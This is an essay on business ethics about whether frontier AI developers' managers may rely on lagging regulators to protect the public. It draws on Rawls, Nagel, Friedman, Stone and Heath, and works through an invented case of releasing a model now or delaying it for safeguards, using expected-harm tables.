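# Who Protects the Public When Regulation Lags Technology: Managers, the Division of Moral Labor and Catastrophic AI Risk

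## How managers, law and regulators share responsibility for the public

The division of moral labor is an arrangement in which some agents may set certain moral aims aside because other agents or institutions are responsible for them. A defense lawyer, for example, may argue for a client she believes is guilty because the prosecutor, judge and jury are responsible for the trial's other aims. Defenders of profit-seeking in business often apply the same reasoning to company managers. On this view, managers focus on making and selling things at a profit, while legislatures, regulators, courts and market rules, together called background institutions, protect the people whom companies might hurt. Many of those people are third parties, who neither own the company nor trade with it. For a large company, these third parties are mostly the general public.

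New technologies strain this arrangement because somebody has to notice a danger and write a rule against it before the rule can protect anyone. In most industries the losses in the meantime are bearable, and a court can order compensation for them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time, may be an exception. Some researchers think future models could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or worse, which nobody could compensate for. If lawmakers and regulators are late to address such a risk, it is unclear who protects the public until they do, and whether managers may keep acting as though somebody does.

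### Rawls on justice as a task for institutions

The idea comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that justice primarily concerns what he called the basic structure of society, meaning the main political, legal and economic institutions and the way they jointly distribute rights, opportunities and income. His principles of justice apply to that structure and don't determine what a shopkeeper should charge or which job a graduate should take.

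*Elements of Equality* (Cheng, 2020) lays out Rawls's two reasons for focusing on institutions. Institutions have a deep and pervasive influence on people's characters and prospects. Fair deals between individuals can also make later deals unfair. Even if everyone starts with a just share and every later bargain is honest, wealth can collect in a few hands over several generations, leaving the people born last to bargain on poor terms. Laws on tax, inheritance and schooling can prevent this, but buyers and sellers cannot, because none of them can trace how a single sale affects the overall distribution. Rawls compared such laws to the player draft in professional basketball. The draft gives last season's champions the last pick of new players, which keeps the teams fairly even and lets each team simply try to win.

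Martin (2016) stresses in *A non-ideal global basic structure* that the division of moral labor serves liberty as well as fairness. If institutions correct the overall result of everyone's transactions, individuals can live by fairly simple rules of conduct instead of the complicated ones they would otherwise need to keep that result just.

Rawls wrote in *Political Liberalism* (1993, p. 269) that if such a division of labor "can be established", individuals and associations may pursue their own ends, "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system the necessary corrections" are being made. Companies are among these associations. Mäkinen and Kourula (2012), in *Pluralism in Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, describe a firm in Rawls's scheme as a voluntary organization that may have its own goals and reward people for serving them, which a liberal state may not do with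 its citizens. The firm has this freedom because citizens collectively design and control the structure around it.

The permission therefore depends on what institutions actually do, and a manager who wrongly believes that a regulator is controlling some danger does not meet the condition. Rawls did not say in that passage what people owe one another when the condition fails, and "if the division exists, you are free" does not settle it. The freedom might end altogether, end only for the harms that no institution covers, or be replaced by some new duty. Rawls did hold, as Cheng notes, that individuals have a natural duty to support just institutions and to create them where they do not exist, so even on his view private actors always keep some of the responsibility.

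### Why the division frees individuals

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, traced the need for the division of moral labor to a split inside each person. *Equality and Partiality* argues that everyone has both a personal standpoint, from which their own projects and attachments come first, and an impersonal one, from which every life counts equally. Without the impersonal standpoint, individual perspectives would simply clash and there would be no morality, but a morality that demanded impartiality in every act would leave nobody a life of their own. Nagel would therefore give most of the impartial work to institutions. The state taxes and redistributes, and citizens who support it may then favor their own children and plans.

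Daniel Cohen's (1993) review of *Equality and Partiality* brings out a difficulty that Nagel saw. Institutions depend on the support of the people they relieve of impartial concern, but under democratic politics, those people tend to learn to treat public institutions as a means to private ends. An arrangement in which people are told to leave the public good to the state can therefore produce people who weaken the state. The worry applies with some force to companies, which have more money for politics than most citizens do.

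Samuel Scheffler, whose account of the division is probably the most developed, begins from a conflict of values. The norms of personal life concern our friends, family and the people we deal with, while the norms of political morality, such as justice and equality, reach much further. He thinks that neither set reduces to the other, so a good society needs to honor both, which it does by assigning each set to the agents suited to it. Porter (2011), in a review of Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition*, writes that when the basic structure does its job properly, individuals can live by the values of small-scale relationships without compromising their commitment to justice.

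In his 2005 symposium with Munoz-Dardé, Scheffler wrote that the division of moral labor is "not an apology for economic self-interest". Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, again denied that Rawls's focus on institutions makes room for the unrestrained pursuit of selfish interests. The personal life that Scheffler and Nagel want to protect consists of friendships, families and individual projects, and a corporation has none of these. A manager who appeals to the division of moral labor on the company's behalf therefore needs some other reason why the company should be free of wider aims. The usual reason is that competition for profit efficiently gets people the goods they want at low cost. That is a respectable reason, but it rests on benefits to society, so it weakens as the expected damage to society grows.

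Some philosophers reject the division of moral labor even for individuals. G. A. Cohen, whose objection Cheng examines, asked why people who vote for equality should forget about it when they negotiate their salaries. If a talented surgeon works less hard unless she earns far more than others, inequality is necessary only because of her choice. Murphy similarly argues that the same fundamental principles govern institutions and personal conduct (*Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, 1998). Cheng defends Rawls by arguing that people who reason freely will always disagree about how to live, so a theory of justice cannot demand that they all organize their lives around equality. This defense seems sound for the choice of a career, but it is much weaker for a company that exposes strangers to a risk of death, because the objection to doing so does not rest on any contested view of the good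 life.

### How institutions divide the work among themselves

Public institutions also divide the work of protecting the public. A legislature sets general rules, an agency fills in the details and inspects, and courts hear claims and protect rights. Rawls relied on a similar division, in which one set of rules governs individual contracts and other institutions correct the results that many contracts jointly produce. Nagel, in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, calls this an ethical division of labor. An official may attend to a narrow set of considerations because other officials attend to the rest. A legislature, for instance, may pursue good results with few scruples about individual cases because courts enforce constitutional limits on what it can do. Nagel warns against mistaking the limits of one office for the limits of morality. The boundaries of a role, he writes, usually "presuppose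 a larger institutional structure without which they would be illegitimate".

Nagel had secretaries of defense in mind, and state officials may use methods, such as taxation and conscription, that no company may use. Two of his points still apply to managers. First, a role can entitle people to use its powers mainly for those it serves, but it does not relax the prohibitions on harming anyone else. Second, a bad institution can bear part of the blame for what its officers do, but this excuse becomes less plausible as an officer's power and independence increase, and the chief executive of a large technology company has a good deal of both.

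How much responsibility falls to companies depends on what the state has taken on. Mäkinen and Kourula compare six political theories by the tasks that each gives to the state, markets and firms, including the task of dealing with externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside an activity that the activity's price does not reflect, such as the harm from factory smoke. In classical liberalism, the tradition of the economist Milton Friedman, a limited state enforces contracts, keeps markets competitive and holds externalities down, while firms concentrate on economic tasks. In welfare-state capitalism, the state does considerably more, but its failures and gaps in information leave some room for firms to take on political tasks. Libertarian laissez-faire has no coercive institution to deal with externalities and leaves responsibility for them to private parties that regulate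 themselves.

The comparison suggests that light regulation is hard to combine with narrow duties for managers, because the theory that gives the state the smallest role leaves the most moral work to companies. Friedman's manager can concentrate on profit because, in Friedman's theory, the state deals with the smoke. Without that state, the manager's position resembles the libertarian one, in which the company is responsible for the smoke.

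### The argument for profit-seeking managers

Rawls and Scheffler wrote mainly about the distribution of income and opportunity, and Nagel also wrote about public office. Applying their work to a manager whose product might injure the public takes several further steps, set out below.

1. Companies that compete for profit within a framework of rules supply goods and services more efficiently than companies that pursue many social aims at once.
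2. Their activities can harm third parties, and somebody must protect those people.
3. Background institutions have this protective task and perform it adequately.
4. Background institutions are also better placed than managers to perform it, because they answer to the public and can bind all competitors at once.
5. When others perform a protective task adequately and are better placed to do so, one may leave it to them, provided that one obeys their rules and does not obstruct their work.
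6. Managers may therefore pursue profit within the rules without giving separate weight to the safety of third parties.

Premises 1 and 4 are broad claims about markets and governments, and premise 5 is a moral principle that most people accept in daily life, as when they board a bus without inspecting its brakes. Premise 3 is different because it can hold for bakeries but not for chemical plants, or fail in one decade and hold in the next. People arguing about business sometimes infer premise 3 from premise 4, as if the body best placed to do a job must already be doing it. A fire brigade is better placed than the neighbors to put out a fire, but that doesn't protect a town that has no brigade.

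"Adequately" does not mean perfectly. Road law leaves many deaths each year, and few people conclude that carmakers must therefore take over the work of the transport ministry. For any particular harm, however, premise 3 and the proviso in premise 5 seem to need at least five things to be true:

1. Some institution covers the harm, so that it falls within a law or an agency's remit.
2. That institution understands the harm well enough to choose a sensible response.
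3. It acts in time, before the harm occurs or at least before the harm becomes irreversible.
4. It can enforce its rules against companies that would rather ignore them.
5. The companies it governs do not undermine it, for example by capturing its staff, hiding information from it or lobbying away its powers.

Each of these requirements can fail alone. An agency with excellent scientists may lack the legal power to inspect. A strict law may cover only last decade's products. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new hazards, reduces the requirements to knowledge and control, where control combines technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. The longer list above is more useful for judging managers because it separates failures that companies merely encounter from those they help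 cause.

The fifth condition is the easiest to underrate, because companies can erode an institution without breaking any law. The same article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and other natural resources. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can sustain. Those who profit from fishing push for optimistic estimates, politicians find it convenient to agree, and fleets overfish despite laws meant to restrain them. Uncertainty about the harm, which falls under the second condition, makes this political pressure more effective.

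### Regulatory lag and the Collingridge dilemma

Regulatory lag, also called the pacing problem, is the time between the appearance of a technology's risks and the arrival of rules that control them. It arises partly because an innovation's benefits are easier to see than its harms. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, people usually foresee the benefits, which are concrete, come quickly and go to identifiable buyers and sellers. The harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and collective. As a result, the people who gain organize early, when those who lose may not yet know they are losing.

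David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, a society must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold together, writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Early on, when engineers can easily alter a design, too little is known about its social consequences to justify controlling it (Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By the time the consequences are plain, factories, jobs, habits and political interests have grown up around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

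The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but they point to different remedies. A faster legislature would help if the problem is slow procedure, but if the problem is ignorance, it would still not know what to prohibit.

History refutes the starkest form of the dilemma, which implies that technology cannot be adequately controlled. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience and finds remarkable success in the United States and other industrial democracies. Often the new technology posed a familiar danger. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants whose chemistry scientists understand. Regulation of such hazards catches up late, after the public is already driving millions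 of dirty cars. Those who want controls tend to lose at first and win later, as the growing damage strengthens their case and engineers show that the remedy is affordable.

Nuclear power is a harder and more instructive case. Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology. Its worst accidents are rare and follow complicated paths, so neither calculation nor experience gives a reliable estimate of the risk. Yet the article counts civilian nuclear power among the successes. It puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004 after tighter controls. The article attributes nuclear safety to conditions that made the technology easier to control. Designers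 could build in several layers of protection, a small number of facilities held most of the risk, competent organizations ran them, and nearly everyone agreed that the danger called for strict rules. In most countries, at least, people were frightened enough to insist on precautions before the accidents happened.

We can't safely assume that frontier AI will follow either course. According to the article, the hazards that societies manage badly include those with newly identified causes, those that depend heavily on how people and governments react to an innovation, and those that arise from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three descriptions. But fairly few companies build the most capable models, which gives regulators some of the concentration that helped them with reactors.

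The article calls the pattern of lagging and then catching up a success only where the natural systems under pressure do not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly. Society can learn from the first ten thousand dirty cars, but a catastrophic disaster could leave few people to learn from it. For catastrophic risk, the third condition, acting in time, therefore has to mean acting before the first disaster.

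Collingridge wanted societies to keep technology corrigible rather than wait for full knowledge, so that people could still correct their mistakes without undue expense or disruption. His remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected, include keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, choosing designs that perform acceptably even when planners have misjudged something, and limiting how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Most of these measures work best early, when the people best able to carry them out are often the ones building the technology. A regulator may not exist yet, but the developer already has the design and the test results and decides when to release.

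### An invented case

The following case is invented, and its figures are not estimates of any real model or company. A frontier AI developer has finished a new model. Its managers can release the model now or delay the release to build safeguards. The options differ in the company's expected profit and in the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion.

| | Release now | Delay for safeguards |
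|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Chance of a $10 trillion disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The managers know these figures. No law requires the delay.

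## The view that managers need only obey the law

The simplest answer to the release case is that the managers may release the model now. They would break no law and earn the owners an extra $1 billion. If a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster is too high, legislators should prohibit such releases. The best-known defense of this view is Friedman's (1970) *New York Times* essay, *A Friedman doctrine*.

### What Friedman permits and forbids

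Friedman argues that an executive is the owners' employee, so she should run the company as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible "while conforming to the basic rules of the society". He includes both law and "ethical custom" among those rules. At the end of the essay he restates the limit as staying within the rules of the game, meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud. A manager therefore may not lie to customers, even when lying would be profitable.

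Friedman's view leaves more room for good works than his reputation suggests. If the owners want something other than money, as the founders of a hospital do, their manager must pursue that instead. Sole proprietors may spend their own money however they like. Executives may give away their salaries, refuse to work for certain companies or resign. A company may also pay for things that look charitable but serve its long-run interest, such as amenities that attract workers to its town.

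Friedman does object to executives spending the company's money on public aims that neither the law nor the company's interest calls for. In one of his examples, which resembles the release case, an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. Friedman calls this a tax. Shareholders pay it through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages, and the executive alone decides how to spend it. Democracies divide the power to tax among branches of government and make its use accountable to voters, whereas this executive is "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist". Friedman adds the practical objection that knowing how to run a company does not teach anyone how to fight inflation, or what share of the cost one company should bear.

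The practical objection is much weaker for frontier AI than for inflation, because a developer probably knows more about its own model than any official does. Friedman's political theory also reveals a gap in the comparison with taxation. He writes that an ideal market rests on unanimity, meaning that nobody coerces anybody and everyone who joins a deal benefits from it or can stay out. But the people whom a dangerous model might kill have joined no deal and cannot opt out of the risk. Friedman accepts that unanimity is sometimes unattainable and that politics must then decide. So when third parties are harmed, his manager cannot appeal to the consent that justifies ordinary trade and must rely entirely on the state having made a decision.

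If read broadly, "ethical custom" might fill the gap. Most societies have some custom against knowingly exposing strangers to a risk of death for money, and a manager who took it seriously might have to delay the release. Friedman probably did not read custom so broadly, since he objected to spending more than the law required on reducing pollution, which also harms strangers. Custom also takes time to form, and people have had far less time to settle how much testing a frontier model needs than engineers have had with bridges.

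### Jensen on serving several objectives

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the American economist Michael Jensen argued that managers need one criterion for choosing between options and for judging how well they have done, and that it should be the company's long-term market value. His argument rested on accountability. Suppose a board tells its chief executive to pursue profit, good jobs and clean air, without saying how to weigh them against each other. She can then excuse lower profits by pointing to cleaner air, or dirtier air by pointing to jobs. Because she can defend almost any result, nobody can hold her to account, and she has more freedom to serve herself.

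Some historical evidence supports this worry. *The Corporation's Place in Society*, Rauterberg's 2016 review of a book by the philosopher Joseph Heath, describes Heath's survey of state-owned companies in the mid-twentieth century. Governments expected these companies to make a profit and serve social aims. The companies tended to be unprofitable and failed to deliver many of the social benefits, and some resisted the state's own attempts to regulate them. State ownership may explain part of this record, since a government can cover its company's losses for years.

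Jensen's argument allows limits on how managers pursue profit, because a limit is not a second objective. An airline can maximize profit while refusing to fly any aircraft that fails inspection, and its owners can still judge the managers by profit alone. A frontier AI developer could similarly maximize profit while releasing only systems whose chance of causing disaster is below a fixed limit. Someone must still set that limit, and Jensen, like Friedman, assigned the job to government. He also held that maximizing a company's value maximizes social welfare only when there are no externalities or monopolies, and a risk of mass death that the company does not pay for is an extreme externality.

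### A Rawlsian case for legislation

Friedman distrusted government, but egalitarian premises can lead to a similar division of tasks. Rönnegard and Smith (2023), in *A Rawlsian Rule for Corporate Governance*, ask how a society that followed Rawls's principles would protect people from corporate harm. They compare constraints from outside the company, mainly legislation, with constraints from within it, such as giving employees or customers a share of control. Under their rule, society should first choose whichever kind of constraint better protects basic liberties, which they think include a right not to be harmed by a company's products. It should then choose whichever form of control, by shareholders or by a wider group, makes companies most efficient. They think this will often mean choosing legislation in the first step and shareholder control in the second.

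Rönnegard and Smith prefer legislation mainly because it does not depend on bargaining power. A company can dictate terms to a weak group, and a seat on the board may not help that group if the other members outvote it. A product safety law protects people whatever the board decides. It also spares companies from negotiating the same protections separately with each group. R. Edward Freeman and William Evan, who favor giving these groups control rights, object that legislators cannot tailor rules to each company. Rönnegard and Smith grant the point but reply that general rules will still do better in many circumstances.

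This is a good argument for passing laws, but it gives little support to a manager who exploits their absence. Rönnegard and Smith claim only that a Rawlsian society would rely "primarily" on legislation, and they describe an idealized society in which the necessary regulations are already in force. They leave open the empirical question of which constraint works better. In a footnote they add that a company's social responsibilities depend on which ones the state has already assumed. Their comparison also has little bearing on corporate conscience as such, because the case against board seats rests on voting and bargaining, and neither is involved when a chief executive declines to release a product she believes is dangerous.

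### Stone on why law falls short

Christopher Stone, an American law professor, attacked the law-only view in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). He argued that law mostly reacts to events. A company's chemists and engineers can often foresee a danger long before legislators hear of it, and some of the damage done in the meantime may be irreversible. Legislators also depend on companies for facts, such as what a laboratory test found or which substances workers are breathing. And companies help write the rules that govern them, through lobbying and their dealings with agencies.

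George Stigler, Friedman's colleague at Chicago, found that regulation partly reflects the self-interest of the industries subject to it (ProMarket, 2022). That self-interest can also favor stricter laws. Private prisons, for example, have lobbied for longer mandatory sentences. The Harvard law professor Mark Roe argues that in corporate governance, managers can often weaken the rules that apply to them, and rules that follow public outrage tend to be too brittle. If the same is true of AI, a country that waits for a disaster before regulating may get a law that is both late and poor.

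If managers need only obey the law, a great deal depends on whether the law is good, but Friedman's theory gives them no reason to refrain from weakening it through lobbying. He thought companies harmed a free society when they presented self-interest as social responsibility, yet he declined to ask executives to stop, because that would itself be a call for social responsibility. By the same reasoning, he could hardly ask them to stop lobbying against safety rules, provided they lobbied honestly.

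Stone thought the law often failed even after it was passed. *The Conscience of a Corporation* (Hirschtick, 1976), a review of his book, sets out his reasons. Fines are designed for a company that calculates like one rational person, but a division with its own profit target may keep bad news from headquarters. The company pays the fine, and the managers who made the decision usually do not. Prosecutors struggle to identify those managers, courts often accept ignorance as an excuse, and insurance may cover any remaining liability.

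Stone therefore wanted to change how companies make decisions. He proposed public directors for the 262 largest American companies, legally defined posts for critical tasks, and impact studies before any significant action. He observed that only a qualified lawyer may represent a company in court, but the company may choose anyone to evaluate its laboratory data. A frontier AI developer that picks its own safety testers would have much the same freedom. But most of these reforms need legislation, so they can also arrive late. Stone's answer to the argument that executives have promised shareholders a profit is more useful to a manager deciding before any reform has passed. According to Hirschtick, Stone did not read this as a promise to seek profit "in every way possible".

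### How defenders of the view reply

One reply is that companies are still bound by law when no statute addresses a new product, because courts can apply the law of fraud and negligence without waiting for a legislature. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, describes the standard position in law and economics that managers should maximize profit because general legal sanctions "do or can" redress any harm that businesses inflict. Elhauge rejects this position, and one reason for doubt is that sanctions that can redress a harm, but do not yet do so, offer the public only hypothetical protection. Even with sanctions in place, no company could pay for the harm caused by a catastrophe.

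Elhauge also denies that American law requires managers to maximize profit. The law gives them considerable discretion to sacrifice profit for the public interest, and Rauterberg, citing the same article, notes that no state has a statute requiring them to maximize it. So a manager can legally delay the release. If she says that her legal duties force her to release now, she is probably wrong, at least in the United States, and needs a moral argument such as Friedman's to justify releasing now.

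Defenders also warn that early rules can do harm. Collingridge's point that people know little about a technology's effects early on strengthens this warning. A Hoover Institution essay on corporate fraud argues that no legislature can reduce risk to zero and that rules written in advance catch honest companies along with crooked ones, so a sensible legal system must rely partly on punishing people after they have done wrong. This is persuasive for fraud, where courts can jail the culprit and sometimes recover the money, but much less so where the first offense could cause a catastrophe.

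Still, this advice is for legislators. Their ignorance is a good reason not to write a general rule, but it doesn't excuse managers who know more, such as those in the release case, who know that delay would cut the chance of disaster to a tenth. A legislature that holds off on regulating an immature technology may even be counting on companies to use what they know.

One reply is that the absence of a law can itself be a decision. Friedman considers the objection that some problems are too urgent to leave to slow politics, and answers that people who say this have "failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens" and now want executives to give them what voters would not. On this reasoning, a manager who adds safeguards the law does not require is overruling the public.

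### Deliberate and accidental silence

Whether Friedman's answer works depends on why there is no law. Sometimes a legislature has examined a risk and chosen to allow it. Legislators who set a highway speed limit of 70 miles an hour know that a limit of 60 would save lives, but they have judged that faster travel justifies the extra deaths. The absence of a stricter rule can then be called deliberate silence. A carmaker that capped all its cars at 60 for the public's good would be substituting its own judgment for the legislators'.

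In other cases the law is silent by accident, because nobody with authority has considered the risk. The statutes may predate the technology, the facts may be known only inside the laboratory, or a bill may still be awaiting debate. Regulatory lag produces this kind of silence. Friedman's answer does not apply to it, because the advocates of a safety rule have not failed to persuade a majority if the majority has never heard of the danger.

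Many real cases fall between the two. A legislature may have debated AI risk when models were far weaker, and so have accepted only those models' risks, not their successors'. It may have held hearings while companies withheld their worst test results. Or most members may want a rule that a committee chair refuses to bring to a vote. Rauterberg calls it an illusion that managers owe nothing further when government fails to correct a market failure, partly because well-documented defects in the legislative process make it hard for even responsive democracies to pass desirable laws. A bill's defeat is therefore some evidence of what the public wants, but not very strong evidence.

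A defender of this view could appeal to the principle that the law permits whatever it does not forbid. The principle is important because people should not go to prison for breaking rules that nobody had made. But it concerns only what the state may do to a manager after she acts. The division of moral labor requires someone to be protecting the public when she acts, and the principle does not show that anyone was.

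Managers can also abuse the distinction, calling the silence deliberate because they want to release a model or accidental because they enjoy making policy. Rather than rely on an impression of the political mood, they should check the public record for whether officials had substantially the same figures as the company, considered this particular risk, and had a realistic chance to prohibit it.

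### What the view requires in the release case

Suppose first that legislators had the developer's figures, weighed a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster against the benefits of an early release, and voted against requiring a delay. Friedman's argument is strongest in this case. By delaying, the managers would spend $1 billion of the owners' money on safety that the public's representatives had declined to require. One could still object that the disaster would harm the whole world, which no national legislature represents. But within the country, the managers could fairly say that the legislators had made the decision.

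Now suppose that nobody outside the company knows the figures. The delay would reduce the expected loss to the world from $10 billion (a thousandth of $10 trillion) to $1 billion, but no official has had the chance to ask for it. A follower of Friedman should first check whether the delay is in the owners' interest. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion and a disaster would wipe it out. Delay lowers the chance of disaster by 9 in 10,000, which saves the owners an expected $450 million, less than half of what the delay costs them. Only a company worth more than about $1.1 trillion would gain from waiting. Self-interest would lead a very large developer to delay and a smaller one to release, although the danger to everyone else is the same.

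The owners would also have to live through the disaster, and they may not want an extra $1 billion on these terms. Since Friedman's manager is supposed to do what the owners want, she should find out whether they want the money rather than assume that they do.

If the owners do want the release, the rule against deception still forbids the managers to tell customers or officials that the model is safe. Friedman's essay does not clearly forbid silence, but silence would undercut the managers' justification, because they cannot leave the decision to legislators while withholding the information needed to make it. Telling legislators on the morning of the release would be little better, since it would probably be too late for them to respond.

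A manager who holds that legislators should fill gaps in the law should therefore disclose the risk and delay the model's release long enough for them to respond. The view does not specify how long that is. An unlimited wait would let a deadlocked legislature block any product by doing nothing, while a week would give legislators no real chance to act. But if officials receive the figures, have a fair chance to act and still decline, their inaction is deliberate, and on this view the company may release the model.

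## The view that managers must not profit from harms the law has missed

Friedman's manager may release the model once officials have had a fair chance to object. Joseph Heath accepts most of Friedman's case for profit but would stop her much earlier. Under his market failures approach, managers may seek profit but not by exploiting market failures, even when the law allows it. A market failure occurs when competition does not produce an efficient result, for example because a company can harm other people without compensating them. Heath derives the prohibition from the reason for letting companies compete.

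### Why society permits competition

Companies routinely do things to each other that would be unkind among neighbors. A supermarket may cut its prices knowing that a family grocery nearby will close as a result. The law encourages this kind of competition. As Rauterberg points out in explaining Heath's view, managers who agree with rivals to keep prices up can go to prison, even though the agreement would leave all their companies better off. Heath calls the market a staged competition, which society sets up for the benefit of everyone other than the competitors.

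Everybody else gains because competition tends to be efficient. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, give the example of someone who finds a lost bicycle. The finder values it at $40, and its owner would pay $50 to have it back. If the finder sells it back for $45, both are better off. Economists call a change that helps at least one person and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, and they call an outcome Pareto efficient when no such change is possible.

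Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome if, among other things, buyers and sellers are fully informed, no company has power over prices, new companies are free to enter, and nobody's production harms outsiders. Heath argues that companies in such a market could compete only by offering new, better or cheaper products.

Friedman could accept all of this, but Heath disagrees with him about what follows when one of the conditions is missing. Suppose a factory saves $1 million a year by emptying its waste into a river, and the people downstream suffer $3 million worth of illness. This makes the owners richer but society as a whole poorer. Society lets companies pursue profit because this usually makes people better off, and that reason does not justify a manager in pursuing profit like the factory's extra $1 million.

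Managers do not have to keep the efficiency of the whole economy in mind. *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (von Kriegstein, 2016) compares them to soccer players, who entertain a crowd best by trying to win. Heath also appeals to a division of moral labor, in which markets promote efficiency and the welfare state deals with inequality. On his view, managers may therefore leave the fair distribution of income to others, but they cannot leave efficiency to others in the same way, because the division assigns that task to markets.

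### McMahon's and Heath's rules

The philosopher Christopher McMahon set out the basic idea in 1981 and called it the implicit morality of the market. He argued that if markets exist to be efficient, people in business should behave in ways that meet the conditions for efficiency. Efficiency requires well-informed buyers, for instance, so a seller should not lie, use deceptive packaging or even leave a customer's mistaken beliefs about a product uncorrected.

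Moriarty (2019), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, argues that McMahon's and Heath's theories are fundamentally the same. They may differ on one point that matters for dangerous products. McMahon let principles of ordinary morality, such as the duty to do no harm, override the demands of efficiency, whereas Heath wrote that those demands are "pretty much all there is to business ethics" in market transactions. Moriarty notes that Heath never explained the "pretty much".

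Heath wants managers to act as though competition were perfect, even though it isn't. The main rules in his *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) are:

- Keep negative externalities to a minimum.
- Compete only through price and quality.
- Reduce the gap between what the company knows and what its customers know.
- Do not put up barriers that keep competitors out.
- Do not behave opportunistically toward customers or other companies.
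- Do not ask the government for tariffs or similar protection.
- Do not oppose regulation that aims to correct market failures.

Heath gives a shorter list in his later book, *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023). According to *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists* (Mejia and Mass, 2024), he asks companies to use market power with restraint, minimize negative externalities, avoid creating or exploiting gaps in information, and avoid conduct that makes contracts more costly to arrange.

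For a frontier AI developer, the rule on externalities is the most important because it covers the chance of a disaster. The "minimum" may be more than zero, however. Endörfer and Larue point out that some river pollution may be efficient if the people downstream prefer cheaper goods to slightly cleaner water. They add that a company could hardly know the right amount, since it would need to know how much each of those people minds the pollution. The rule is easier to apply when the harm is very large compared with the cost of preventing it.

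The rule on regulation fills a gap in Friedman's theory, which gave managers no reason not to lobby against safety laws. For Heath, a company that defeats a sound safety law is profiting from the harm the law would have prevented. A developer that sincerely thinks a bill is badly drafted could propose another way to control the same risk, but opposing every version would be hard to defend on Heath's terms.

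*Moving Beyond Market Failure* objects that Heath misclassifies some political conduct, because when companies seek privileges from the state at the public's expense, the failure is the government's rather than the market's. This distinction may matter for deciding what to reform, but it does little to excuse the company, which would still be profiting from a failure it helped to cause.

### Norman and the ideal regulator

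Governments commonly justify laws on pollution or product safety by pointing to market failures. Wayne Norman, a philosopher at Duke University, thinks the same principles should guide companies where no such law exists, a view he calls the self-regulation approach. In *Rawls on Markets and Corporate Governance*, Norman (2015) treats market failure as inevitable wherever large companies compete, so some failures will always escape regulators.

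Von Kriegstein's resulting test is roughly that managers should behave as if they were complying with an ideal regulatory regime. The test is useful because a law may be missing for reasons unrelated to whether the conduct is harmful. Regulation may lag behind technology. Laws are also general rules that don't fit every case well, and enforcing one against every company may cost more than it saves.

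The imagined regulator should know what the company knows and care about everyone the product affects. It should allow some risks, since a good safety agency also considers what people would lose without the product. Norman adds that some profits from market failure are harmless or even useful. For example, governments give inventors temporary monopolies to let them recover the cost of research. A company that enters an overpriced market also profits from weak competition, but its entry makes competition stronger.

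Governments also regulate for reasons other than efficiency. A country might limit the risk that any company can impose on strangers, even if allowing more risk would bring greater benefits. Von Kriegstein finds it unclear whether companies should act on such reasons when no law requires it, and he notes that Norman's version is neutral on the point.

Under the test, an informed vote by legislators against requiring a delay would seem to be evidence of what a good regulator would do, and it might be strong evidence if they had weighed benefits that the company overlooked. Friedman would treat the vote as permission to proceed, but neither Heath nor Norman would, because the legislators might have yielded to lobbying or ignored the people abroad whom a disaster would also kill.

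### The expected harm in the release case

To apply the test to the release case, we can set the expected harm of each option against the company's profit.

| | Release now | Delay for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected harm to the world | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Net result | Loss of $5 billion | Gain of $3 billion |

Releasing now does more expected harm than the company earns, and delay is better by $8 billion. A regulator could bring about the delay without a ban by charging the developer for the expected harm. A developer that cared only about money would then lose $5 billion by releasing now and make $3 billion by waiting. On Heath's view, the manager should therefore wait even though nobody charges her for the harm.

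Pareto efficiency does not support this verdict, because delay makes the owners $1 billion poorer and so is not a Pareto improvement on releasing now. Moriarty observes that McMahon and Heath shift to a looser standard when they discuss real markets, and he suggests calling it Kaldor–Hicks efficiency. By that standard, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. The delay meets this standard because the public gains $9 billion in expected safety and the owners lose $1 billion.

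Some conventional defenders of shareholder value would probably object to the early release too. Rauterberg quotes a treatise on corporate law by Henry Hansmann, Reinier Kraakman and their coauthors, who see little merit in a system in which employees or creditors lose $2 for every $1 that shareholders gain. Releasing now would cost the public an expected $9 for every extra $1 of profit to the developer.

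The table leaves out the model's users, who may gain far more than they pay. For instance, an earlier release might lead to earlier medical discoveries. These benefits could reverse the answer, but only if having the model sooner were worth over $8 billion more to users than they paid.

Delay would still be worthwhile if the managers had overestimated the safeguards' effect eightfold. They estimate that the safeguards reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 9 in 10,000, but a reduction of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to make the safeguards worth $1 billion.

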